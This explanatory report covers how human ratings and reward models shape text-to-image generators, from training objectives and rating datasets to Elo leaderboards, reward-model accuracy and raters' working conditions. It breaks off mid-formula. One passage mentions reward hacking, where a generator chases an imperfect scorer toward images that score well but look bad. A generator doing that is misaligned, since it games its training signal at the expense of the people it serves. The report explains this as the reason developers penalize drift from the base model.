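# Human and Automated Feedback on Generated Images in the Development of Text-to-Image Models

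## How a text-to-image model is trained and where feedback enters

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description into a picture. The first modern ones, in the mid-2010s, drew blurry images a few dozen pixels wide. Since 2022, systems such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 have come close to the quality of photographs and human-drawn art. These models first learn from a very large collection of captioned images. People and automated scorers then judge the pictures the model produces, and developers use the judgments to discard pictures or change the model. In this report, the generator is the model under development, and the prompt is the text it works from.

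### From noise to an image

Most current generators are diffusion or flow models, which start from random noise and turn it into an image over a series of small steps. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the idea as a process of corruption and its reversal: noise gradually destroys a training image, and the network learns to run the process backwards. In a flow model, with the formulas as *NanoFLUX* (2026) gives them, one step of training goes like this:

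1. Take an image x and its caption from the training set.
2. Draw random noise ε of the same size, and a random number t between 0 and 1.
3. Blend the two: (1 − t)·x + t·ε.
4. Give the network the blend, the number t and the caption, and have it predict ε − x, the direction that leads from the image to the noise.
5. Square the error and adjust the network's weights to make it smaller.

Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 0.8, its noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25. The blend is then 0.5, and the right prediction is −1.2. Walking back a quarter of the way along that direction, 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2), restores the original 0.8. (In practice an encoder first compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, and the blending happens there.)

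When a user types a prompt, there is no original image to restore, so the generator starts from pure noise. It predicts a direction, moves a small distance along it, and repeats the process, often a few dozen times. At the start, almost any image could lie behind the noise. Because the network is trained to minimize squared error, it predicts an average over all these possible images. The first steps therefore settle only the rough layout, and later steps add detail. The caption matters because it narrows the set of possible images.

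Diffusion models work in much the same way. They mix in the noise on a different schedule, and the network often predicts the noise or the clean image instead of a direction. These are the main differences between the two families, according to *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (Feng et al., 2026).

The squared error doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the image, so a badly cropped snapshot counts as much as a prize-winning photograph. If one in twenty training images captioned "a dog" crops out the dog's head, a generator that matches its data perfectly will crop out the head in one in twenty of the images it makes for that caption.

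The copying could in principle be literal. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) shows that a model which meets the diffusion objective exactly, on a finite set of images, can only reproduce those images. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) concludes that any novelty in diffusion models' output comes from their failure to optimise the objective perfectly. Real generators do fall short of it in this way, at least when they have enough data. In experiments on small greyscale portraits, *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) found that copying began later in training when the training set was larger. With 32,768 faces, the error on unseen faces was still close to the error on the training faces after 11 million steps. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, found the same trend on several image collections,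 with new samples replacing memorised ones as the collection grew. A large generator therefore mostly copies the mix of its training images, with their usual subjects, styles and faults.

### The stages of development

Filtering the data is the first chance to change that mix. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the full order of stages for a generator from the Chinese company Alibaba. The first stage uses eight filters to remove corrupted files, images that are too small, duplicates, inappropriate content, wrongly rotated images, images with abnormally little or much information, pairs in which the image and caption do not match, and overlong captions. Filtered datasets are still very large, with about 800 million images in *Lens* (2026) and about 1.3 billion image–text pairs in *Mage-Flow* (2026). Automated scorers are already used at this stage. Some of the images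 they score are synthetic, as part of the *Lens* collection is, but none come from the generator being developed, because it does not exist yet.

Pre-training on this collection takes up most of the effort. Qwen-Image-2.0 trained for 700,000 steps at low resolution and another 250,000 at resolutions up to 2,048 pixels. A second stage like this, between general pre-training and later training, has become common, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). Developers usually select images more strictly as training proceeds. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) requires images to score above 60 from an automated aesthetic judge for this middle stage and above 65 for the selection after it. The model still learns only from captioned images, not from judgments of its own output.

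The next stage is fine-tuning on a small, carefully chosen set of images. Qwen-Image-2.0 was fine-tuned for about 10,000 steps on images that had passed strict filters and manual selection. *SeFi-Image* (2026) lists criteria such a filter can use: aesthetics, sharpness and exposure, composition, a clear subject, and whether a caption could describe the picture faithfully. For *JoyAI-Image*, human experts set the standard. Taste affects training at this stage only through the choice of examples, since the generator can still learn by imitation as before. Some developers take the examples from the generator itself. *CRAFT* (2026) starts from 10,000 prompts, has a language model write refined versions of them, generates images for all of these and filters the results with three automated scorers. In such a setup, fine-tuning is the first stage at which judgments of generated images change the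 generator.

Preference training depends on such verdicts. The generator makes new images, a judge scores or compares them, and training makes the generator more likely to produce images like those the judge rates higher. The judge is usually a reward model, a model trained on human judgments to score images. The Qwen Team used separate reward models for aesthetics, prompt match and portraits, and shifted the weights between them during training so that no single score dominated. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the generator from before this stage, called the base model, for comparison. All training after pre-training, including fine-tuning, is called post-training.

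Testing also involves judging generated images, this time to decide whether the new version is better. Qwen-Image-2.0 was tested on LMArena, a public site where users choose between two images generated from the same prompt without knowing which model made each one. After release, a service can run safety classifiers on prompts and generated images and block anything that violates its content policy. Blocking an image does not change the model unless the case is later used in training.

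The Qwen Team's system collects failures from tests and users and sorts them by probable cause. If the reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) fell short, the system adjusts the rewards. If the model lacked knowledge, the system searches for more training data, which people review before use. If the generator could have drawn the picture but misread the request, the fix is to change a separate program that rewrites prompts. Later stages therefore feed back into earlier ones, and a complaint about one version can end up in the training data of the next.

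### Reward minus a penalty for change

Preference training needs a brake. No scorer is perfect, and a generator that chases the score without limit will find images that score well and look bad (reward hacking). Most methods therefore charge the generator for moving away from the base model. For a given prompt, write p₀(x) for the probability that the base model produces image x, p(x) for the same probability after training, and r(x) for the reward. The aim is to make this as large as possible:

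average reward under p − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over all images, weighted by each image's new probability p(x). It is zero if nothing has changed and large if the trained generator often makes images that the base model hardly ever made. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

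This problem has an exact solution:

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The distribution p* gives each image its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z, the total of these products, so that the probabilities add up to one. With this p*, the quantity to maximise equals β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at p = p*, where the divergence is zero. *DreOPD* (2026) gives this proof for flow models. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) has the same result for diffusion models, but its β is the inverse of the one used here, so a large value means strong feedback.

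Take a prompt for which the base model makes only three types of image. Type A appears 70% of the time and earns reward 0, B appears 20% of the time and earns 1, and C appears 10% of the time and earns 2. With β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. They turn 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 into 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74, and dividing by the sum, 1.98, gives about 35, 27 and 37%. Lower values of β go the same way:

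| | A | B | C | Average reward | Chance that two images differ in type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.40 | 46% |
| β = 1 | 35% | 27% | 37% | 1.02 | 66% |
| β = 0.5 | 9% | 19% | 71% | 1.62 | 44% |
| β = 0.25 | 0.2% | 4% | 96% | 1.96 | 7% |

At β = 1, the penalty is large enough to keep the generator from producing only C. Doing so would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of log 10, about 2.30, for a net score of −0.30. The unchanged base model scores 0.40, and the mixture in the table scores 0.68. As β falls, the penalty for change shrinks and C dominates. Mild feedback adds variety in this example because the base model was so heavily skewed towards A. Stronger feedback then reduces variety sharply, and going from β = 0.5 to 0.25 removes most of what was left while raising the average reward by a fifth.

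The exponential can turn small differences in reward into large differences in probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with β = 0.001, a value they call common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two outputs that were equally likely before this training more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

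GX-Chen and colleagues also show that when two outputs earn the same reward, this feedback does not change how likely they are relative to each other. Suppose type C comes in two compositions, which the base model draws 9% and 1% of the time, and both earn a reward of 2. The ratio between them stays nine to one at every β, so the rarer composition stays rarer even though the judge scores it just as highly. They ran their experiments on language and chemistry models, but this result follows from algebra, so it also holds for images.

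*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes the loss of variety, and that the KL penalty only counteracts it. A moderate β doesn't give lasting protection if developers keep replacing the base model that the penalty compares against. Training at β = 1, taking the result as the new base model, and training at β = 1 again gives exactly the β = 0.5 row of the table. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns of this cumulative effect in DiffusionNFT, a training method that aims at the same reweighted distribution in a different way.

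Measurements on real generators mostly fit the formula. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after reinforcement learning on a reward for drawing the right objects in the right number, colour and place. The average difference between images for the same prompt fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24 on their scale. Part of that drop is harmless, because images can be wrong in many different ways and fewer were wrong after training. The result was worse without the KL term, with every image taking on the same pale background and different starting noise producing nearly identical compositions. Changing the algorithm may help less than one would hope. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compared two methods and found that they lost about as much variety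 for a given gain in reward, although one raised the reward much faster.

The formula suggests that feedback can only pick out images the base model was already making, and this roughly holds for much of what Zhang and Liu tested. On single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, one image from the trained generator was as good as the best of 4 to 10 from the base model. But on spatial relations ("a cup left of an umbrella"), the base model got 16% of images right and the trained generator 94%. On 31 such prompts, the base model had failed in all 32 attempts at each, and the trained generator succeeded 93% of the time. This does not strictly contradict the formula, because 32 failures do not prove a probability of zero, and an exponential can make a very rare image common. However, the generator learns from the images it samples during training, and it would seldom have sampled a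 correct one for these prompts. Zhang and Liu attribute the improvement to all prompts sharing one network, so that success at placing some pairs of objects carries over to others. They tested this explanation only through its predictions, on one base model and one algorithm.

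## How people judge generated images

The formula in the previous section takes the reward r(x) as given. In practice, a reward starts with people who rate images, and they can only answer with the options they are given. Suppose a generator makes three images for the prompt "two cats on a red sofa". Image A is beautiful but shows only one cat. Image B shows both cats, but one has five legs. Image C gets the cats right, but the light is dull and the sofa is closer to brown than red. Which image is rated best depends on the rater and the rating task.

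### What each rating task records

The simplest task is to accept or reject each image. It is quick, and developers can use the answers directly to filter images. But raters have different standards. A strict rater might reject three cat pictures that a lenient rater would accept, and neither rater's answers would show how the pictures differ in quality.

Asking raters to choose between two images avoids the problem of differing strictness, because strict and lenient raters can still prefer the same image. Each choice produces a preference pair, which consists of two images for one prompt and a record of which one the rater preferred. The pair doesn't show how much better the preferred image is, or whether either image is any good. If raters must choose, those with no preference also have to pick arbitrarily. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) tried three layouts for a rating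 app: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with the option of a tie. The last did best on both agreement between raters and user engagement.

Ranking collects more information from each rater. A ranking of k images contains k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four images and 36 for nine. These comparisons aren't independent, though, because a rater who mistakenly ranks the best of nine images last gets eight pairs wrong.

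Scoring each quality separately helps explain why raters preferred one image to another. A beautiful image that leaves out the cat the prompt asked for would score well for beauty and badly for matching the prompt, while an image of an animal with a fifth leg would lose points for that error. But the scores alone don't settle which image is better, because someone still has to decide how much weight to give each quality. Raters also use scales differently, so two people who think equally well of an image can give it different scores.

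A rater can also mark specific faults, by clicking on the fifth leg in B and on the word "two" in the prompt for A. Developers then know where the fault is and which word the image doesn't match. This works less well for C, because the dull light affects the whole image.

People who use a generator often see several images at once, and some rating tasks do the same. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), raters imagined looking for a picture for a work presentation and compared whole grids of images. Agreement between the three raters' graded answers was modest, from 0.33 to 0.58 depending on the set of prompts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025), about 100 paid raters saw 16 images in four columns, five times in a row, and each time chose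 a column by its single best image. This fits how people use generators, since they usually want one picture, but it also means that the other three images in a column don't affect the choice, however bad they are.

### Four datasets and their raters

Four public datasets from 2023 show how differently people can go about collecting such judgments.

Kirstain and colleagues found volunteer raters for Pick-a-Pic through social media. A user typed a prompt into a web app, got two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the loser with a new image and the user chose again, until the user changed the prompt. Because the winner stayed on the screen, one strong image can appear in many consecutive pairs.

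In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired raters through a professional annotation company to build their dataset, ImageRewardDB. Raters first scored each image from 1 to 7 on overall quality, match with the prompt, and fidelity (whether things have the shape and parts they should have). They also ticked boxes for problems such as sexual content or deformed bodies. They then sorted the images into five slots from best to worst, and the software rejected any order that contradicted the earlier scores. Deformed bodies were the most common problem, at about 21% averaged over the types of prompt.

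Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) employed 57 contractors for HPDv2, the dataset presented in *Human Preference Score v2*, with 50 ranking images and 7 checking their work. Many prompts that people write for image generators are strings of style words, and 15% of those in the source collection named one artist, Greg Rutkowski. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences, which raters could follow more easily.

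*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced RichHF-18K, a dataset of detailed feedback on about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic. Trained annotators clicked on faulty regions of each image and on words in the prompt that were missing from the image or shown wrongly. They then scored the image from 1 to 5 on plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. Three annotators judged each image, and the work took around 3,000 hours in total, or a little over three minutes per judgment.

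| Dataset | Collected by | Raters | What they decided | Size | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, first version | Kirstain and colleagues | 4,375 app users | Which of two images they preferred, or a tie | 583,747 pairs, 37,523 prompts | Outsiders matched the user's choice 68.0% of the time (guessing: 56.8%) |
| ImageRewardDB | Xu and colleagues | Contract raters, 95.8% with college-level education | Scores for each image, then an order of 4 to 9 images | 136,892 pairs, 8,878 prompts | Two raters agreed on 65.3% of pairs |
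| HPDv2 | Wu and colleagues | 57 contractors | An order of 4 images (9 or 10 in the test set) | 798,090 pairs, 433,760 images | Two raters agreed on 78.1% of pairs |
| RichHF-18K | Liang and colleagues | 27 trained annotators, 3 per image | Faulty regions, ignored words, four scores | About 18,000 images | All three gave the same score for about 25% of images, and were within one point for about 85% |

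HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic are closer in size than their pair counts suggest. HPDv2's nearly 800,000 pairs come from only about 111,500 rankings, because a ranking of four images counts as six pairs. Pick-a-Pic also contains repetition. Wu and colleagues found that 35% of its examples come from the 5% of distinct prompts that occur more than 50 times.

Agreement also depends on how easy the comparisons are, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean more careful raters. HPDv2 includes images from generators of very different quality. Its raters agreed 93% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 65% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with version 1.4. The second figure is almost the same as the one for ImageRewardDB, where people mostly compared Stable Diffusion images with each other. So when two images are about equally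 good, two people pick the same one roughly two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. Developers trying to improve an already good generator mostly face comparisons of this kind.

Pick-a-Pic's 68% measures how well the researchers' friends and colleagues predicted what users chose for their own prompts. Random guessing scores above 50% because the scoring gives half a point when only one of the two answers is a tie. Kirstain and colleagues attribute the low figure to users having a picture in mind that they don't fully describe. Some of the disagreement could also come from users who would choose differently if they saw the same pair again.

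The datasets also use different definitions of "better." The HPDv2 guidelines tell raters to put a good-looking image above a badly distorted one even if the distorted one fits the prompt better, and to choose the one that fits the prompt better when the two look about equally good. Raters following these guidelines would put cat picture A above B. ImageRewardDB's rules usually lead to the same order because they place fidelity and harmlessness above matching the prompt. A Pick-a-Pic user who needs two cats for a birthday card can prefer B. The contract raters for ImageRewardDB and HPDv2 worked with machine translations of the prompts, so they sometimes judged whether an image fit the translation rather than the original prompt.

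Letting strangers request any image also means that some will request sexual ones. Kirstain and colleagues blocked prompts that contained listed phrases, banned users who made sexual images, and filtered the prompts again before publication, but they acknowledge that sexual images remained in the published dataset. Blocking phrases can't prevent a sexual image that comes from an innocent-looking prompt. Liang and colleagues had annotators flag and skip such images, which removed about 300 of their 16,000 training images. Wu and colleagues screened their prompts twice before generating any images.

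Researchers still use these datasets. *FestDPO* (2026) uses the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which has grown to 851,293 pairs. The first version keeps an anonymous identifier for each user, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these identifiers to test, for each of the 631 most active users, whether the person's earlier choices predict their later ones. HPDv2 doesn't allow such a study because Wu and colleagues did not record which rater made which choice.

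A newer dataset, HPDv3, aims for cleaner labels through stricter selection of both raters and image pairs. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that candidate raters had to match the verdicts of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and that 9 to 19 people then judged each pair. For training, the researchers kept only pairs with a confidence above 95%, which left 1.17 million comparisons. This filtering removes careless answers, but also pairs on which people have good reasons to differ, so the remaining data make taste look more uniform than it is.

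### Detailed feedback against a single verdict

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models trained on detailed feedback are better at predicting what people like, as they should be if that feedback holds more information. At first, the researchers found that these models were worse. They started with about 5,000 images, each rated from 1 to 4 by nine people for use as a phone background, on a T-shirt or in a presentation, and averaged each image's ratings into one score.

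One model learned to predict this score directly. The others first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was distorted, bright or funny, and whether it matched the nouns and verbs of the prompt. They then combined these attributes into an overall score. The direct model did better on images it had not seen, and it needed only one label per image.

The researchers then used two of the models to choose among newly generated images and asked people which choices they preferred. The direct model got 25.6% of the votes and the detailed one 24.9%, with the rest "unsure", so the direct model's advantage in predicting scores had not made it better at picking images. Detailed questions also took longer to answer. People took 53 seconds on average to give an overall preference, and 186 seconds in total to answer the eight questions about image quality. Some of that time yielded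 little information, since 98.6% of answers about which image was funnier were "unsure".

The first result may reflect poor attribute labels, since these came from AI models rather than people. A second experiment avoided this problem by using a made-up target, in which a fixed rule classed each image as good or bad based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. This time, a model trained on those three attributes beat the direct one. Adding further attributes helped little, and a model that had only the wrong attributes did far worse. Detailed feedback can therefore help when developers know which qualities determine people's judgments, but they usually have to guess.

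Liang and colleagues compared their annotators' plausibility scores with the output of PickScore, a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic's choices, and found a correlation of only 0.01. Their own model, trained on their annotators' detailed labels, reached 0.69. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since their model learned from the same annotators and PickScore is meant for comparing images of the same prompt. Still, it suggests that overall preferences may carry little information about flaws such as extra fingers, which is another reason to collect detailed labels. Those labels also have biases. The annotators marked more faces and hands than necessary, and the researchers repeatedly had to tell them to be less strict.

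### How votes become an Elo rating

Public leaderboards such as LMArena compare generators through blind votes on prompts that visitors type in. The site can turn these votes into an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. If model A has the rating R_A and model B has R_B, the formula predicts that A wins with probability

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After each vote, A's rating changes by K · (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. K sets how large these changes are. If A is rated 1,069 and B is rated 1,000, the formula gives A a 60% chance of winning. With K at 32, A gains about 13 points if it wins and drops about 19 if it loses. When A wins 60% of the time, the gains and losses cancel out and the gap stays near 69 points.

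Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change the predicted win rates. A lead of 100 points predicts a win rate of 64%, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%. A model that leads a leaderboard by 69 points is therefore expected to lose about two in five votes against the runner-up.

Small gaps in Elo ratings can easily be due to chance. If two equally good models are compared 1,000 times, chance often moves the win rate by up to three percentage points in either direction, or about 22 Elo points. With 10,000 votes, the margin shrinks to about 7 points. Updating the ratings after every vote also makes them depend on the order in which votes arrive. A leaderboard can avoid this by fitting all the ratings to all the votes at once. The underlying formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into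 the probability that one side wins. It is also used to train reward models.

A single rating also doesn't show which kinds of images a model is good at. A generator that wins every vote on photographs and loses every vote on posters can have the same rating as one that is average at both. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of prompts, which visitors determine on an open site. Kirstain and colleagues calculated Elo ratings from the choices of their app's users, so those ratings reflect what people on social media wanted to generate in early 2023.

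### Raters who disagree about harm

Pooling votes also hides differences between people, which matters more when they are judging whether an image is harmful than whether it looks nice. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built a dataset called DIVE to measure these differences. They recruited 637 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and balanced them across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 images with their prompts, and rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

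Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is partly because the researchers deliberately favored images that had split earlier raters. The images also came from a contest to make generators produce unsafe pictures, so they are far from typical output.

For any one image, the differences between groups were small. The probability that a woman's harm rating was higher than a man's was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 between Black and White raters. It was 0.503 between raters aged 18 to 27 and those aged 44 or more, a difference that is statistically detectable but negligible in practice. The probabilities fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for ethnicity when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image.

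Small differences can still change decisions, because a safety review usually ends in a yes or a no. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from one group and compared them with panels of everyone else. Panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged for bias 24 to 28 images that the other panels would probably have passed, about one in eighteen of the 450 images in that category. Combinations of traits also mattered. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with each other nearly 1.4 times as much as with everyone else, a far stronger pattern than for young raters as a whole.

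Raters trained in a written safety policy had already judged the same images. By majority vote, they called 24% of the images unsafe, and they missed many that the DIVE raters considered harmfully biased. Nobody recorded the policy raters' backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the difference came from the policy or from who the raters were. Asking a small AI model to answer as a member of each group raised its correlation with the human ratings from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still too weak for the model to replace asking the group itself.

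### Paid raters and what they see

The DIVE raters earned $22.50 for a session that took 37 minutes on average, or about $36 an hour. Wu and colleagues report paying their rankers 20 yuan an hour, a little under $3 at the time, although they write elsewhere in the paper that the contractors preferred not to disclose their pay. Nabati and colleagues' raters earned more than the living wage in their countries.

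*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 people in the United States who train and test AI systems of all kinds, not just image generators, and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% got paid when there were none. A union's survey may attract people with complaints, which could skew the percentages. Two findings bear on the quality of the feedback: 87% said they regularly got tasks without adequate training, and of those with a target time per task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the work accurately.

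*Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts — And They're Horrified* (Cox, 2026), a September 2026 investigation for the news site 404 Media, uses internal documents to describe how contractors judge image edits by Microsoft's assistant Copilot. At least hundreds of contractors do this work. According to Digital Trends' *Copilot photo uploads can reach human reviewers, and faces reportedly aren’t blurred*, a contractor gets a photo that a user has uploaded, the user's instruction and two edited versions. The contractor checks whether each edit follows the instruction, leaves the rest of the picture alone and looks free of defects, and then picks the better one. Under the guidelines, contractors should go with their first impression when in doubt.

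Many of the requests are sexual. Contractors described instructions to shorten a woman's skirt or enlarge her breasts, material that promotes anorexia, and a prompt that seemed designed to produce a suggestive picture of young girls. The faces are not blurred, so the people in the photos, who may never have used Copilot, are recognizable. According to Digital Trends, Microsoft responded by pointing to its terms of use and gave product improvement as one of its reasons for using customer data. The investigation does not show how often uploads reach a reviewer.

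Other projects have given raters some protection. ImageRewardDB's raters could skip tasks that made them uncomfortable, and DIVE kept each image hidden until the rater chose to look at it. One Copilot contractor asked for a way to flag unsafe content after receiving a set of upskirt photos. The contractors judge quality and don't decide what Copilot should refuse, so a verdict on such a task records only which edit better carried out the request. If Microsoft trains on these verdicts, the training will push the model towards doing such edits well.

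## Reward models that predict which image people prefer

Reinforcement learning requires more judgments than people can supply. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run with more than 1,000 updates of 384 images each, or about 400,000 images. Developers therefore train a reward model on a fixed set of human choices and use it to score the images generated during training.

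### From a preference pair to a score

PickScore, by Kirstain and colleagues, uses one of the simplest methods to score an image against a prompt. It starts from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. One network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and another turns the image into a list of the same length. To get the score, PickScore multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and scales the sum. In the original CLIP, a high score means the text fits the image. Preference training adjusts the networks so that the score also reflects which images people choose.

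Training on one preference pair goes like this:

1. Score both images for the prompt c, which gives r(x_w, c) for the image the rater preferred and r(x_l, c) for the one the rater rejected.
2. Subtract to get the gap d = r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c).
3. Turn the gap into a probability, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). This is the model's prediction that a person would choose x_w.
4. Compute the loss, −log σ(d), and adjust the network's weights to make it smaller.

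Step 3 is the Bradley–Terry model again in different units, with one point of reward worth about 174 Elo points. Minimising the average loss over all pairs is the same as maximising the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the choices people made.

Suppose the model scores one image 1.5 and the other 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer the first image. The loss is 0.31 if the rater does and 1.31 if the rater chooses the second image, which the model gave a 27% chance. The second outcome also changes the model more, because the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice, which is 0.73 instead of 0.27.

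When 73 out of 100 raters choose image A, the average loss is lowest at a score gap of about 1. The gap therefore measures how one-sided the vote is. If every rater prefers A, the ideal gap is very large, even if they all find A only very slightly better. As with Elo ratings, the loss depends only on score differences, so it doesn't make the score of a cat picture comparable with that of a landscape.

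To suit their data, Kirstain and colleagues trained the model to predict 50% for each image in a tie, and gave less weight to pairs from often-repeated prompts so that a few popular prompts wouldn't dominate.

Some developers train on absolute scores instead. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) compares a reward model trained on pairs with one trained to reproduce the score a rater gave each image. The generator trained with the score-based model made images with finer texture and fewer visible faults. A reward model can also take in two images at once and name the better one, but *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that its answer can change when the images swap places. Comparing images this way also takes more computation, since 16 images form 120 pairs but need only 16 individual scores.

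### From CLIP to the generator's own features

Nearly all of these models start from a network already trained on images, called the backbone. Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP, a relative of CLIP, and let the features of the prompt and the image interact before a small network computes the score. Trained on about 8,000 prompts, this version predicted 65.1% of human choices, compared with 63.0% for a version built on CLIP. The BLIP version reached 63.1% with only 1,000 prompts, so it matched the CLIP version with about an eighth of the data. The model soon began to memorise its training pairs, so Xu and colleagues had to freeze some of its layers. HPSv2, by Wu and colleagues, returned to CLIP but was trained on far more comparisons.

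The table shows how often each model gives the higher score to the image people preferred, on test pairs from four datasets. Most of the figures come from *HPSv3* and from Yang and colleagues.

| Reward model | Backbone | Human judgments used in training | ImageRewardDB | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | – | None | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
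| ImageReward (2023) | BLIP | Just under 137,000 pairs | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore (2023) | CLIP | 584,000 pairs | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 (2023) | CLIP | 645,000 pairs | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 1.5 million pairs | 66.8% | 72.8% (retest: 65.1%) | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| VisionReward (2026) | CogVLM2 | 98,000 yes/no answers, 44,000 pairs | – | – | 81.7% | – |
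| DiT-Reward (2026) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Same mixture as HPSv3 | 67.0% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 77.6% |
| HPSv3++ (2026) | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 191,000 pairs on top of HPSv3's | 66.0% | 70.5% | – | 86.7% |

PickScore and HPSv2 each beat the other 2023 models on the test set from their own raters, partly because those raters also supplied their training data. On HPDv3, which has images from newer generators, CLIP does no better than chance and none of the 2023 models scores above 66%. The two figures for HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic come from the model's developers and from Yang and colleagues, who retested the released model with the dataset's official procedure. Pick-a-Pic contains ties, so different ways of counting them could explain the gap.

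HPSv3 is meant to judge both poor and excellent images. Earlier datasets consisted mostly of Stable Diffusion output, so they contained few excellent images. Its dataset, HPDv3, has 1.08 million text-image pairs and extends HPDv2 with images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. It also includes about 58,000 photographs that ranked in the top tenth of their category by an automated aesthetic score, and about 332,000 Midjourney images with their users' choices.

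The backbone also changed, to a vision-language model (VLM), which processes images and text together and can answer questions about them. This change seems to have mattered more than the data. When the developers trained CLIP in the same way, it scored only 63.5% on HPDv3, less than the older PickScore. A VLM with 2 billion parameters scored 66.3% but did worse than CLIP on the other three test sets. Only the version with 7 billion parameters reached 76.9%.

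HPSv3 also uses an uncertainty-aware loss. For each image, the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over scores. The predicted probability that a rater prefers the first image is σ(r₁ − r₂) averaged over both distributions. If the means are 1 apart, the predicted probability that the higher-scoring image is preferred is 73% when both standard deviations are close to zero, about 68% when they are 1, and about 62% when they are 2. If the rater picks the lower-scoring image, the loss is about 0.97 with standard deviations of 2, compared with 1.31 when they are close to zero. The network can therefore reduce the loss from a possibly careless answer by predicting larger standard deviations instead of changing the means to fit it. The gain in accuracy was small, from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3 and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic.

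A reward model with 77% accuracy per pair can still rank generators much as people do, because its errors partly cancel out over many images. When *HPSv3* ranked 11 generators by their average scores, its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. HPSv2 reached 0.87 and plain CLIP 0.30.

None of these scores comes with a reason. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, whose first author also led ImageReward, addressed this by breaking the judgment into 61 yes/no questions, such as whether the details are refined. Raters answered the questions for 48,000 images and agreed with each other 89% of the time. A VLM then learned to give the same answers. The score is

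R = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₆₁a₆₁

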